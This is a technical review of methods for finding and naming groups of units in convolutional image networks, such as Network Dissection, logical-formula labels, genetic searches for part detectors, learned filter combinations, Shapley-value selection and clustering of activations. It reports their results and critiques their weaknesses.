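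Networks can develop object detectors without being trained on labels. When Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to write captions for photographs, it developed many of them. Networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as putting the pieces of an image back in order, developed many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network that learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. These results fit the view that units learn to detect whatever helps with the training task.

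Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps. Each step used 256 images, so the network had by then processed about 2.6 million images, roughly one pass through the 2.4 million photographs in that edition of Places. Individual units changed what they detected during training, although the layer as a whole did not go through a texture stage before an object stage. Units 74 and 108 detected roads before they detected cars and airplanes, which are the labels for units with those numbers in the MIT CSAIL list. A group selected from one snapshot of the network may therefore be wrong for a later one.

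Further training on a different task also changes the groups. Zhou and colleagues continued training an object-trained AlexNet on scenes, and 139 of the 256 fifth-layer units kept their label. Two dog detectors became detectors of horses and cows, and a unit for white dogs became one for waterfalls. In most of the 117 units that changed, the old and new concepts looked alike in some way, most often in shape (47 units) or texture (31).

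Two networks with nearly the same accuracy can also differ greatly in their detectors. Batch normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues conjecture that the rescaling makes it easier for training to mix the units of a layer. The effect cannot be a general rule, since ResNet and DenseNet also use batch normalization and had the most detectors. Starting from different random weights barely changed the number of detectors. Training without dropout, which switches off random units during training, led to more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

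Layer width mattered more. Bau and colleagues widened the fifth layer from 256 to 768 units and replaced the fully connected layers above it with an average of each map. Accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point, but the numbers of detectors and distinct concepts both rose substantially. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or additional concepts may not help it recognise scenes.

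### Rotating the units

All these counts depend on the assumption that it makes sense to label a single unit. Szegedy and colleagues disputed this in 2013 because, as Bau and colleagues quote them, they found no distinction between individual high-level units and random linear combinations of them. If that is right, a unit's label has no special meaning, because a random combination of units would have an equally good one.

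Bau and colleagues tested this with the random rotation of AlexNet's fifth layer mentioned earlier. If f(x) is the list of the 256 activations at one position, the rotated layer is

$$r = Q f(x)$$

where Q is a randomly drawn rotation matrix of 256 rows and columns. Each row contains the weights for one new unit, and the squares of these weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 in size. A unit that responded only to wheels now contributes a little to nearly all the new units, each of which also contains a little of everything else.

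If g is the rest of the original network, a network that computes g(Qᵀr) gives exactly the same answers as the original, even though 80% fewer distinct concepts have a detector. Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer part of the way, and the number of concepts with a detector fell further as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects. Both networks lost many detectors, and the scene network, which had more before the rotation, lost more.

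Some rotated units looked better in their top images than they did when scored over the whole collection. Zhou and colleagues show a mixture for "head" whose top images appear highly consistent, although its IoU over the whole collection is lower than that of the best single unit. Someone comparing only top images could easily conclude that mixtures are as good as single units.

The test is good evidence that individual units differ from random mixtures of units, at least for these networks and concepts. Training has aligned many units with concepts people can name, although the network can classify accurately without this alignment.

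Trained combinations of units usually match a concept better than single units do, so the test does not show that single units are the best directions to examine. The scores also don't show whether the network relies on its tree units to recognise a forest. Testing that requires an experiment that switches those units off. If a layer has one excellent unit for a concept and fifty weak ones, the test counts the concept once and leaves out the weak units.

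### Matching units to combinations of concepts

Network Dissection assigns one label to each unit, even when the unit responds to several things. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) instead describes units with logical formulas. The formula "water OR river" covers pixels labelled as either, "water AND blue" covers pixels labelled as both, and "water AND NOT blue" covers pixels labelled as water but not as blue. Each formula defines a region, and its score is again the IoU between that region and the unit's region.

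With 1,105 concepts and three connectives, there are about 12 billion formulas of three concepts, which is too many to try. Mu and Andreas instead use beam search. It starts with single concepts, extends the best ten with every other concept and connective, keeps the best ten results, and repeats this up to a maximum length.

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" labels units with logical formulas that combine several concepts. It tests this on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The mean intersection over union (IoU) rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that includes baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excludes football fields scored 0.17. The single label would have put this unit in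 a group for bullrings, although the unit responds to sports grounds in general.

Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas for 128 random units and judged 88 of them (69%) to be meaningful. The other 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things. Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas with obviously related words. For another 28, the words seemed unrelated but the images had something in common. One of these units, with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", responded to vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. The remaining 10 detected a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that is not blue. These are the researchers' own judgements, and a coherent unit like the one for rails could easily be mistaken for a polysemantic one.

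The rise in IoU is weaker evidence than it looks, because a search that allows longer formulas has more chances to find a good match. La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can raise the score artificially. The size limits contribute to this increase. Three separate concepts that each cover 0.1% of the pixels can score at most 0.2 individually, but joined by OR they cover 0.3% and can reach 0.6. Running the same search on random regions of equal size would show how much of the gain comes from the unit.

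Mu and Andreas also found that the network was more accurate on images that activated better-explained units. The correlation between a unit's IoU and the network's accuracy on images that activated it was a modest 0.31. This doesn't show that those units caused the correct answers, since the images may have been easier.

Beam search can also miss the best formula because it never returns to a candidate it has dropped. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, avoid this by calculating the highest and lowest IoU that any extension of each partial formula could reach. If one formula's highest value is below another's guaranteed lowest value, the program can safely discard the first formula and everything built on it. The search ends with the best formula of the permitted length.

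With up to three concepts per formula, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. For these units, the best formula raised the average IoU only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161. But for at least 73% of them, it contained different concepts from the formula beam search had found. Many units evidently have several descriptions with nearly the same score, so the group a unit is assigned to may depend on a difference of a few thousandths in IoU.

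A formula can also include a condition that can't be tested on the images. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This implies that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, which the collection doesn't contain. The guaranteed search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU and applies the exception only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms.

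### Looking below the strongest activations

All the scores so far come from the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues extended the search to the rest by dividing each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with K-means, a method that groups similar values. They then searched for the best formula of up to three concepts in each range. The table gives averages for the last layer of ResNet-18. A default label is one the search also returns for untrained networks, typically a combination of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey".

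| Range of activations | IoU | Precision | Recall | Units with a default label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 54% | 34% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 16% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 22% | 18% | 0% |

The activation range with the highest IoU has the least informative labels. Weak activations cover large areas, and so do combinations of common colours, so the two overlap a lot even if the unit has learned nothing about colour. IoU values from different ranges are therefore not comparable, and a high score means little without an untrained network's score as a baseline.

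The middle ranges are more informative. One unit responded to streets in several ranges, in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Across all five ranges, La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of 128 units to be polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found for the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues caution that their judgement is subjective, and the default labels in the lowest range may inflate the figure. The other 15% had related labels in every range. Those units are safer to include in a group because they respond to similar things even at weaker activations.

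### Inferring broader concepts from a hierarchy

Broden doesn't record how its labels are related. A unit that fires on both cats and tigers gets a mediocre score for each, and no score for "feline" if Broden lacks that label. *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Massidda and Bacciu) solves this with WordNet, a database that records which concepts are kinds of other concepts. Since every cat and every tiger is a feline, the region for "feline" is the union of the regions for "cat" and "tiger". Regions for broader concepts, such as "carnivore", which includes felines and dogs, and "animal", are built the same way.

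This increased the number of object concepts from 672 to 1,177 without any new labelling. In AlexNet, the inferred concepts made up more than half of those that matched a unit by IoU, even at low cut-offs. One word from the hierarchy can thus replace what might otherwise be a long formula, but only if the unit's concepts belong to the same branch, so the hierarchy would not help with a unit for vertical rails. If cats are the only felines in the images, "cat" and "feline" cover the same pixels and no score can distinguish them.

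Massidda and Bacciu also rank concepts by recall alone, which does not penalise a polysemantic unit for responding to other things. For one ResNet-18 unit, the best match by IoU was "house", at 0.098. By recall it was "bandstand", at 0.631, followed by "pavilion" and "shed". The unit is active on much of the area of the few bandstands in the images, but most of its activity may be elsewhere. Recall is therefore useful for finding every unit that might contribute to a concept, but high recall is weak evidence that a unit is specific to that concept.

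The program then forms larger groups by linking any two units that lie in successive layers and have concepts close enough in the WordNet hierarchy. Each connected set of units becomes a group. One such group in AlexNet contains 27 units that match six clothing concepts, including shirts, sweaters and trousers. Network Dissection would have divided these units among separate labels. Loosening the similarity requirement makes the groups larger, until eventually all the units are linked.

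### Replacing human outlines with a model's

A hierarchy can only combine concepts that somebody has labelled. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept missing from Broden. They also note that a unit that detects something very specific, such as the leg of a wooden stool, will score poorly as a chair detector. *CoSy* (2024), an evaluation of methods for describing neurons, notes that both Network Dissection and the formula search need images with the concepts outlined and apply mainly to convolutional networks.

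*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) removes the need for human-drawn outlines. The user writes a list of concepts, and a segmentation model assigns each pixel to the best-fitting one. The rest of the procedure is the same as before, with five activation ranges and formulas of up to three concepts. The user can add a concept and run the search again, or use separate lists for whole objects and for their parts.

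The test covered 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes and used photographs that also had human outlines. In the highest activation range, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the segmentation model's outlines and 0.070 with the human ones. In the lowest range, it was 0.212 and 0.219. The segmentation model's outlines are evidently good enough to give similar scores, but the slightly higher score in the highest range doesn't mean its labels are more accurate. Each score measures agreement with a different set of outlines, and a segmentation model may make some of the same mistakes as the network under study.

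## Searching for the combination of units that best detects a concept

Scoring units one at a time can produce a poor group even if every score is accurate. Suppose wheels cover 1.5% of the pixels in a collection, and three units each fire on 0.5% of the pixels, always on wheels. Each unit has an IoU of 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33, regardless of which wheel pixels it fires on. But the group's IoU is 1 if the three fire on different wheel pixels, because together they cover every wheel, and only 0.33 if they all fire on the same pixels.

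A unit with a lower IoU can be a better addition to the group. Suppose a fourth unit covers 0.4% of the pixels, on wheels that the first unit misses, and another 0.1% on dinner plates. Its own IoU is 0.4 / 1.6, or 0.25, but it improves the group far more than a duplicate of the first unit would.

| Group | Wheel pixels covered | Other pixels covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0.5% | 0 | 0.33 |
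| First unit and a duplicate | 0.5% | 0 | 0.33 |
| First unit and the weaker unit | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.56 |
| Three units on different wheel pixels | 1.5% | 0 | 1.00 |
| The same three and an irrelevant unit | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.75 |

Finding the best group therefore means comparing whole groups, and there are far too many to try them all. A layer of 256 units contains about 10²⁵ different groups of 16. The search for logical formulas has the same difficulty, though it combines concepts to fit one unit. La Rosa and Gilpin found a way to guarantee the best formula, but the search described next does not guarantee the best group.

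### A genetic search for part detectors

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues looked for groups of filters that detect object parts. Their main network was an AlexNet trained first on ImageNet and then to find objects in PASCAL, a smaller collection of photographs. The part labels came from PASCAL-Part, in which people outlined the parts of the objects in those photographs. After dropping very small and very rare parts, the researchers had 105 parts from 16 object classes, each part with a box around its outline.

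Every local peak on a filter's activation map counts as a detection, however low it is, and the height of the peak serves as the detection's score. The trained correction mentioned earlier then moves and resizes the filter's square receptive field. If the field is centred at (c_x, c_y), the corrected box has the centre and size

$$G'_x = c_x + d_x(\gamma),\quad G'_y = c_y + d_y(\gamma),\quad G'_w = d_w(\gamma),\quad G'_h = d_h(\gamma)$$

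Here γ is a list of eleven numbers: the two coordinates of the centre and the nine activations in the 3 by 3 block around the peak. Each d is a weighted sum of these numbers. A program learns the weights w separately for every pair of filter and part, from peaks whose field is centred inside a labelled box. It minimises

$$\sum_k a_k\,(t_k - w\cdot\gamma_k)^2$$

where t_k is the true shift or size for peak k, and a_k is the height of the peak, so strong responses influence the correction more.

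This correction raises the filters' scores a lot, perhaps too much. The network receives only crops around single objects, and the correction uses the peak's position in the crop, so it can learn where a part usually sits, whatever the filter responds to. With the correction, the best filter in AlexNet's first layer, where filters respond to little more than edges and colours, reaches an AP of 73.0 for the body of a bottle. A bottle's body is nearly the whole bottle, so a box that fills most of the crop will usually be right.

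To define a group, the researchers write a list z with one entry per filter, 1 if the filter belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't. The search looks for the list whose pooled detections have the highest AP:

$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z}\ \mathrm{AP}\Big(\bigcup_{i:\,z_i=1}\mathrm{det}_i\Big)$$

The search uses a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on evolution. It starts with 200 random lists in which each entry has a 2% chance of being 1, so a typical first group in a layer of 256 filters has about five members. The program computes the AP of every list and favours those with higher scores as parents of the next generation. It mixes the entries of two parents with a probability of 0.7 and makes random changes with a probability of 0.3. After 100 generations it has tried at most about 20,000 groups for a part, a tiny fraction of the possible groups.

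### What the search found

The table gives the mean AP over the 105 parts.

| Layer | Filters in the layer | Best single filter | Searched group | Average size of the group | All filters pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 256 | 12.4 | 14.4 | 19.1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 384 | 16.5 | 19.1 | 24.0 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 384 | 17.8 | 21.1 | 24.6 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 256 | 19.0 | 24.2 | 18.8 | 9.2 |

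Pooling all the filters does badly because irrelevant filters add false detections. In the fifth layer, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also tried combining the individually best filters for each part, using as many as the search had chosen. These groups scored 18.8, slightly below the best single filter. The top filters often respond to the same view of a part, so combining them adds few new detections and more mistakes. In one photograph of a car, the individually best filters found two wheels but failed to fit a box around a third that looked much smaller, while the group chosen by the search found all three.

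Groups help more for some object parts than for others. The best single filter for cow heads in the fifth layer has an AP of 24.6, and a group of 34 filters raises this by 17.1 points. For human heads, the search found no group better than the best single filter, which has an AP of 58.2. The AP values don't show why. Cow heads may vary more in appearance across the photographs, or training may have favored a single good detector for human heads.

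Group size is also an unreliable measure of how many filters are needed to detect a part. The search optimises only AP, with no penalty for extra filters, so a filter that neither helps nor hurts can stay in the group. For cow torsos in the second layer, the search selected 45 filters without improving on the best single one.

Whether a network "has" a detector for a part depends on the criterion. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues count a part as detected if its fifth-layer group has an AP above 30, which they consider generous, and 34 of the 105 parts pass. If the group only has to find more than half of the part's instances, regardless of how often it fires elsewhere, 71 parts pass. So for many parts, the group finds most of the instances but also fires on many other things.

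Because PASCAL-Part leaves many parts unlabelled, the researchers also asked people what each filter responds to. For each of the 256 fifth-layer filters and each of the 16 object classes, an annotator saw the ten images of that class that activated the filter most. If at least seven showed the same thing in the highlighted area, the annotator named it. For an average class, 7% of the filters (about 18) matched a part, 3% matched a background such as grass, and 10% matched something else, mostly colours, textures, pieces of parts or several parts together. Most of the remaining filters matched nothing the annotators could name.

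By this test, 59 of the labelled parts had a filter that detected them, compared with 34 by AP. The test is easier because it uses only the ten strongest responses and doesn't require an accurate box. It also found 29 parts that PASCAL-Part does not label, including bicycle spokes and aeroplane noses. A search guided by labels cannot form groups for these parts. One filter responded to car wheels, cow legs and cat paws, so it could belong to three groups without reliably detecting any one part.

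Groups from a network trained on scenes did worse, with a mean AP of 18.1 in the fifth layer, compared with 24.2 for the main network. This may be because classifying scenes depends less on parts of objects. Unfamiliarity with the photographs is unlikely to be the main reason, since a network trained only to classify ImageNet's objects had not trained on PASCAL either, and its groups reached 23.2. VGG16, a deeper network than AlexNet, reached 26.1 after training on object detection.

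### Choosing and scoring on the same photographs

All these scores come from the same photographs the program used to choose the groups. The researchers deliberately made the conditions favourable. The main network had also trained on these photographs, and it saw only crops of the correct object, so a filter for cow heads was never tested on a horse or an empty field. This design is sensible for showing that many parts lack a good detector, because parts that fail under easy conditions would presumably fail under harder ones, but it is less suitable for showing that a particular group works.

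The main danger is overfitting, where the selection fits accidents of the sample. Suppose a part has ten labelled instances, and each of 200 unrelated filters has a 10% chance of hitting any given instance. On average, 14 of the filters will hit three or more instances. A search may well include them because they look useful, but on new photographs they will hit only one instance in ten. With 100 instances, practically none of the 200 would hit 30 or more. PASCAL-Part has plenty of examples of some parts, but the study kept some parts with little more than ten.

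The best single filter also benefits from luck, since it is chosen from 256. A search that compares thousands of groups has many more chances to find a high score by luck, so the 5.2-point gap between the searched groups and the single filters is probably somewhat too large. The network's prior exposure to the photographs seems to matter less, since the ImageNet network scored almost as high. Choosing groups on half of the photographs and scoring them on the other half would show how much of the gain is real.

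The ten searches for car wheels ended with almost the same AP (a mean of 39.42 and a standard deviation of 0.03), but it is unclear whether they chose the same filters, because the reported results of the convergence test include only the size and AP of the groups. Two groups of 16 filters with equal AP could share 15 members or very few. It is therefore safer to treat a searched group as one of several good groups than as the set of filters that the network uses for wheels.

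### How many filters an object class needs

Agrawal and colleagues used a classifier's weights to rank the filters instead of searching through combinations. They studied whole objects, using the filters in AlexNet's fifth layer, and reduced each filter's map to its highest value, which left 256 numbers per object. For each class, they trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. They ranked the filters by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign, then trained new classifiers on the top filter alone, the top two, the top three, the top five and so on up to all 256.

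The table shows how many filters some classes needed to reach a given share of the performance achieved with all 256, before and after the network was trained further on PASCAL's objects.

| Class | 50%, before | 90%, before | 50%, after | 90%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 | 1 | 30 |
| Bus | 10 | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 | 10 | 50 |

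Most classes needed at least 30 to 40 filters to reach 90% of the performance. Further training usually lowered the number slightly, though not for birds. The researchers tried groups of 50, 80 and 100 filters but no sizes in between, so a class listed at 80 may need only 51.

These counts depend on the ranking, and a better choice of filters might reach 90% with fewer. Ranking by weight has some of the same problems as ranking by individual score. If two filters are duplicates, the classifier can divide one large weight between them, and both may then rank below a filter that matters less. Filters with small activations also need larger weights to have the same effect, unless all filters are first scaled to the same range. Since the ranking ignores the sign of the weights, a group for cows may include filters that count as evidence against a cow.

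Reducing each map to its highest value also discards where in the map that value occurred. In a related test on whole photographs, this step lowered the mean AP for naming objects only from 65.6 to 62.5, but lowered the mean AP for locating them from 47.6 to 25.4. Agrawal and colleagues' groups can help decide whether a crop shows a cow, but they were not selected for marking where the cow is.

The finding that classes shared few of their top 50 filters also needs a random baseline. Two sets of 50 filters drawn at random from 256 share about 10 on average, or 19.5%. Related classes were more likely to share filters than unrelated ones.

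### Learning a weight for every filter

Fong and Vedaldi gave every filter in a layer a weight and trained the weights to outline a concept. Their formula has no constant term, so a position where no filter fires never counts as part of the concept. A single firing filter with a positive weight is enough to mark a position, unless the negative weights of other firing filters outweigh it. For example, suppose two wheel filters have weights of 2 and 1.5, and a plate filter has a weight of −3. A position where all three fire is marked because the weights add up to 0.5, but a position where the plate filter and only one wheel filter fire is not, because the sum is negative.

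| Filters that fire | Weighted sum | Marked as wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First wheel filter | 2 | yes |
| First wheel filter and plate filter | −1 | no |
| Both wheel filters and plate filter | 0.5 | yes |

The genetic search pools detections from the units in a group, so a new unit can add false detections but cannot cancel those from other units.

If a concept is small, a program that never marks anything is right about nearly every pixel. Fong and Vedaldi therefore weight the pixels in training by how rare the concept is. If wheels cover 2% of the area in the training photographs, a correctly marked wheel pixel has a weight of 0.98 and a correctly unmarked pixel has a weight of 0.02.

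They also used one set of photographs to choose the best single filter and train the combination's weights, then compared the filter and the combination on another set. The genetic search lacks this check. The table shows the number of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single filter in AlexNet. The second column is for outlining the concept, and the third is for deciding whether a photograph contains it.

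| Layer | Outlining | Deciding whether it is present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

A combination should never do worse than the best single filter on the training photographs, since it can give that filter all the weight. When it does worse on new photographs, the cause is probably the training and not the way the network encodes the concept. The results fit this explanation. For 133 concepts, the fifth-layer combination was worse than the single filter at deciding whether the concept was present, and 103 of these concepts appeared in at most 20 training photographs. When the task was to outline the concept, the combination did worse mostly on concepts with 10 to 100 training photographs or on objects that filled less than 1% of an image.

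The outlining scores, even on a separate test set, don't penalize false detections in photographs without the concept, because both the training and the IoU use only photographs that contain it. A combination for wheels could respond to plates in a photograph without wheels and its score wouldn't drop. The test for presence does include photographs without the concept, and the combinations did well there too. The advantage of combining filters therefore doesn't depend on the lenient IoU, although the outlines may be less specific than their scores suggest.

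To see how many filters a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the filters with the largest weights, ignoring sign, and retrained. Outlining worked best with about 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Adding more filters made the results worse for parts and materials, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to less stable training. Detecting whether a concept was present took up to 50 filters for most categories but only about 15 for scenes. The number of filters a concept needs therefore depends on the task, even within one layer of one network.

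Filters that match a concept well by themselves tend to receive larger weights. In the fifth layer, a filter's individual IoU and its weight (with negative weights set to zero) were significantly correlated for 82% of concepts, compared with 47% in the first layer. This is compatible with the poor results for groups of individually best filters. Across 256 filters, individual IoU separates useful filters from useless ones reasonably well, but it can't be used to identify which useful ones duplicate each other.

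The best single filters for dogs and for trains also had an IoU of zero on many photographs of those objects, often because their activation never reached the threshold. The combination's outlines of dogs and aeroplanes were recognisable in most of a range of examples, including some of its poorer ones, while the single filter's were recognisable only in its better ones.

Combining filters improved scores five- to sixfold in networks trained without human labels, compared with two- to fourfold in networks trained with them. Network Dissection had found few object detectors in networks trained without labels, but some of the missing information may be spread over many units.

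### Selecting units for broad and narrow concepts

A network trained to tell a husky from a Persian cat may have units for "dog" or "animal" even though it never receives those labels. In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi looked for such units using ImageNet's categories and the WordNet hierarchy above them. Their method doesn't need outlines of the objects. It first finds which positions in a layer affect the network's score for a concept by measuring how much the score changes when the activations there change slightly. It rescales these sensitivities to between 0 and 1, then treats positions at 0.5 or above as belonging to the concept and the rest as background.

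The result depends on how the network itself recognises a concept. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, the method would count the water as "boat" and select units that respond to water, a mistake that a human-drawn outline of the boat would have exposed.

A linear classifier L_e then learns to separate the positions for a concept e from those for other concepts and from the background. Wang and colleagues do not use its weights to rank the units, since that would treat the units as independent. They use the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. It measures how much a player adds to a team, averaged over many possible teams. For a unit d, the program draws m random sets S_i of other units and computes

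$$\phi = \frac{1}{m\,|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(L_e^{\langle S_i\cup d\rangle}(r)-L_e^{\langle S_i\rangle}(r)\Big)\right|$$

R is the set of all collected positions. The brackets in the superscript list the units whose activations stay intact, while the program randomises the activations of the others and retrains the classifier. The score is high if using the unit's true activation changes the classifier's output a lot. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so a unit that reliably indicates "not a mammal" can also be included in the mammal group.

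The three wheel units from the start of this section show how duplicates affect ordinary Shapley values. Suppose the first two fire on the same pixels and the third on different ones. The third adds 0.33 to the IoU no matter when it joins the group. Each duplicate adds 0.33 if it joins before the other and nothing if it joins after, so on average it adds 0.17. The third unit gets a higher value because it complements the others, but the values only rank units and do not choose a set. A strict cut-off could drop both duplicates, although the group needs one, and a loose cut-off would keep both.

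Wang and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring units for each concept in one of the last layers of VGG-19. Unit 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributed to "canine". Other units, such as 322 and 347, contributed to several concepts at the same level, in this case "reptile" and "bird". Unit 199 contributed to "bird" and "car", and the bird classifier responded to the wheels of cars. A shared unit can therefore reflect a broader concept, as unit 445 seems to, or a resemblance that a hierarchy of names doesn't include.

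The ranking returns ten units whether or not the layer can detect the concept, so the classifier's accuracy needs checking first. Wang and colleagues also list the top ten mammal units in earlier layers. In the earliest of these, the mammal classifier had an F1 score of 0.04, where F1 combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. In the late layer, it reached about 0.8.

To test the selections, the researchers trained classifiers on only the highest-ranked units and used them to locate objects in ImageNet photographs. The table gives the share of photographs in which the predicted box had an IoU above 0.5 with the true one.

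| Units used | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 64.7% | 59.7% | 53.1% |
| Top 20% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 54.1% |
| Top 40% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| Top 80% | 62.6% | 70.7% | 58.7% |

In VGG-16, the top tenth of the layer's units was enough, while in ResNet-50 accuracy kept rising as more units were added. Another tenth might have worked equally well, so a second test compared 20 units chosen by Shapley value with 20 chosen by classifier weight and 20 chosen at random. The units chosen by Shapley value located whole objects, people, animals and birds best. The test used PASCAL photographs, while the network and the concept hierarchy came from ImageNet, so the advantage carried over to a different image collection.

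The method cannot select units for concepts outside the hierarchy or narrower than the network's own categories. For example, it can select a group for "dog" but not for "dog's leg", unless the network has a category for that part.

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) defines a group by its joint effect on a unit in the next layer. The method collects the image patches that activate that unit most, then looks for the units in the layer below, up to a fixed number, whose removal together would change this collection most. This definition handles duplicates correctly because it captures the large effect of removing two identical units together, even though removing only one may change little. But trying every group would take too long, so the program estimates each unit's contribution separately and keeps the units with the largest estimates. Cao and colleagues found that these estimates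 correlate strongly with the effect of removing one unit at a time, but that check does not cover the joint effect of removing duplicates.

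## Grouping and naming units without labelled pixels

The searches described so far start from a concept and look for its units, so they can't find a group for anything missing from the labels. Researchers can also group the activations first, by how similar they are or how often they occur together, and then identify what each group corresponds to. Models trained on images and captions can now do much of the naming.

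### Clustering activations into visual concepts

At each position in a convolutional layer, the values of all the filters form a list called the activation vector. Two positions that both show a wheel should have similar vectors, even if no single filter detects wheels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, used this idea to look for the parts of six kinds of vehicle.

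The researchers cropped the vehicles out of photographs and ran the crops through VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet. They sampled activation vectors from many positions, scaled each vector to length 1 and clustered the vectors with K-means. K-means assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. They started with one cluster per filter in the layer, which meant 512 in the layer they mainly used, and then merged similar clusters. That left 176 clusters for cars and between 201 and 257 for each of the other vehicles. They call each cluster a visual concept.

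A visual concept detects a part wherever the activation vector p is close enough to the cluster's centre c. Since p has length 1,

$$\lVert p - c\rVert^2 = 1 + \lVert c\rVert^2 - 2\,c\cdot p$$

Only the last term changes from position to position, so the closest positions are those with the largest c · p. This dot product is a weighted sum of the units, with the entries of the centre c as weights. A visual concept is therefore a direction, and the filters with the largest weights form its group.

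For each labelled part, Wang and colleagues compared the best visual concept with the best single filter. They counted a detection as correct if it lay close to the labelled position, for example within 56 pixels. They used two sets of labels: a few keypoints per vehicle, such as headlights, and a denser set of parts that covers most of the vehicle. For the keypoints, they also trained a classifier on the labels to see how much better a supervised method would do. The table gives the mean average precision (AP).

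| Vehicle | Keypoints: filter | Keypoints: visual concept | Keypoints: supervised | Dense parts: filter | Dense parts: visual concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 38 | 45 | 58 | 36 | 53 |
| Motorbike | 35 | 45 | 56 | 53 | 67 |
| Bus | 42 | 49 | 68 | 43 | 53 |
| Bicycle | 40 | 50 | 57 | 75 | 83 |
| Train | 25 | 30 | 49 | 23 | 39 |
| Aeroplane | 26 | 30 | 53 | 28 | 37 |

Picking the best of many candidates favours the larger set. For cars, there were 512 single filters and only 176 visual concepts, so luck is unlikely to explain why the visual concepts did better. Scaling the vectors mattered a great deal, though. Before merging, the visual concepts for car keypoints scored 48 with scaling but only 35 without it, which is worse than the best single filters. The filters' activations relative to each other seem to identify a part better than their overall strength does.

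Many clusters were specific to one viewpoint. When Wang and colleagues tested each car keypoint only from its best viewpoint, scores rose from 45 to 67 for the visual concepts and from 38 to 58 for single filters. A complete group for wheels would therefore need several clusters. Other clusters covered up to four similar-looking parts, such as the side and front windows of a car, and some matched only background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes or the tracks under trains.

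The method doesn't need labelled parts, but it does require knowing which photographs show cars and where the cars are. The test crops contained only the right kind of vehicle, so a wheel cluster that also responds to dinner plates would not have scored lower.

### Splitting a layer into groups that fire together

K-means puts each position in exactly one cluster, which is a problem when objects overlap, such as a dog standing in front of a wheel. Matrix factorization allows several groups to be active at the same position. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah et al., 2018) applied matrix factorization to GoogLeNet, one photograph at a time.

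They arranged a layer's activations in a matrix A, with one row for each position and one column for each unit. A program then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is as close as possible to A:

$$\min_{S \ge 0,\; G \ge 0}\ \lVert A - SG\rVert^2$$

Each row of G defines a group by listing a weight for each unit. Each column of S is a map of how active one group is at every position. In the following made-up example, group 1 has weights of 2, 1 and 0 for the three units, and group 2 has weights of 0, 0 and 3.

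| Position shows | Rim unit | Spoke unit | Fur unit | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near wheel | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Distant wheel | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog in front of a wheel | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Non-negative matrix factorization groups a wheel-rim unit with a spoke unit because their activations rise and fall together. It needs no labels, and it would also group a rim unit with a road unit if they always fired in the same places. Because all the numbers in the factorization must be zero or positive, groups can only add to each other. This makes the reconstruction less efficient, but in Olah and colleagues' experience the groups seem more independent and more meaningful.

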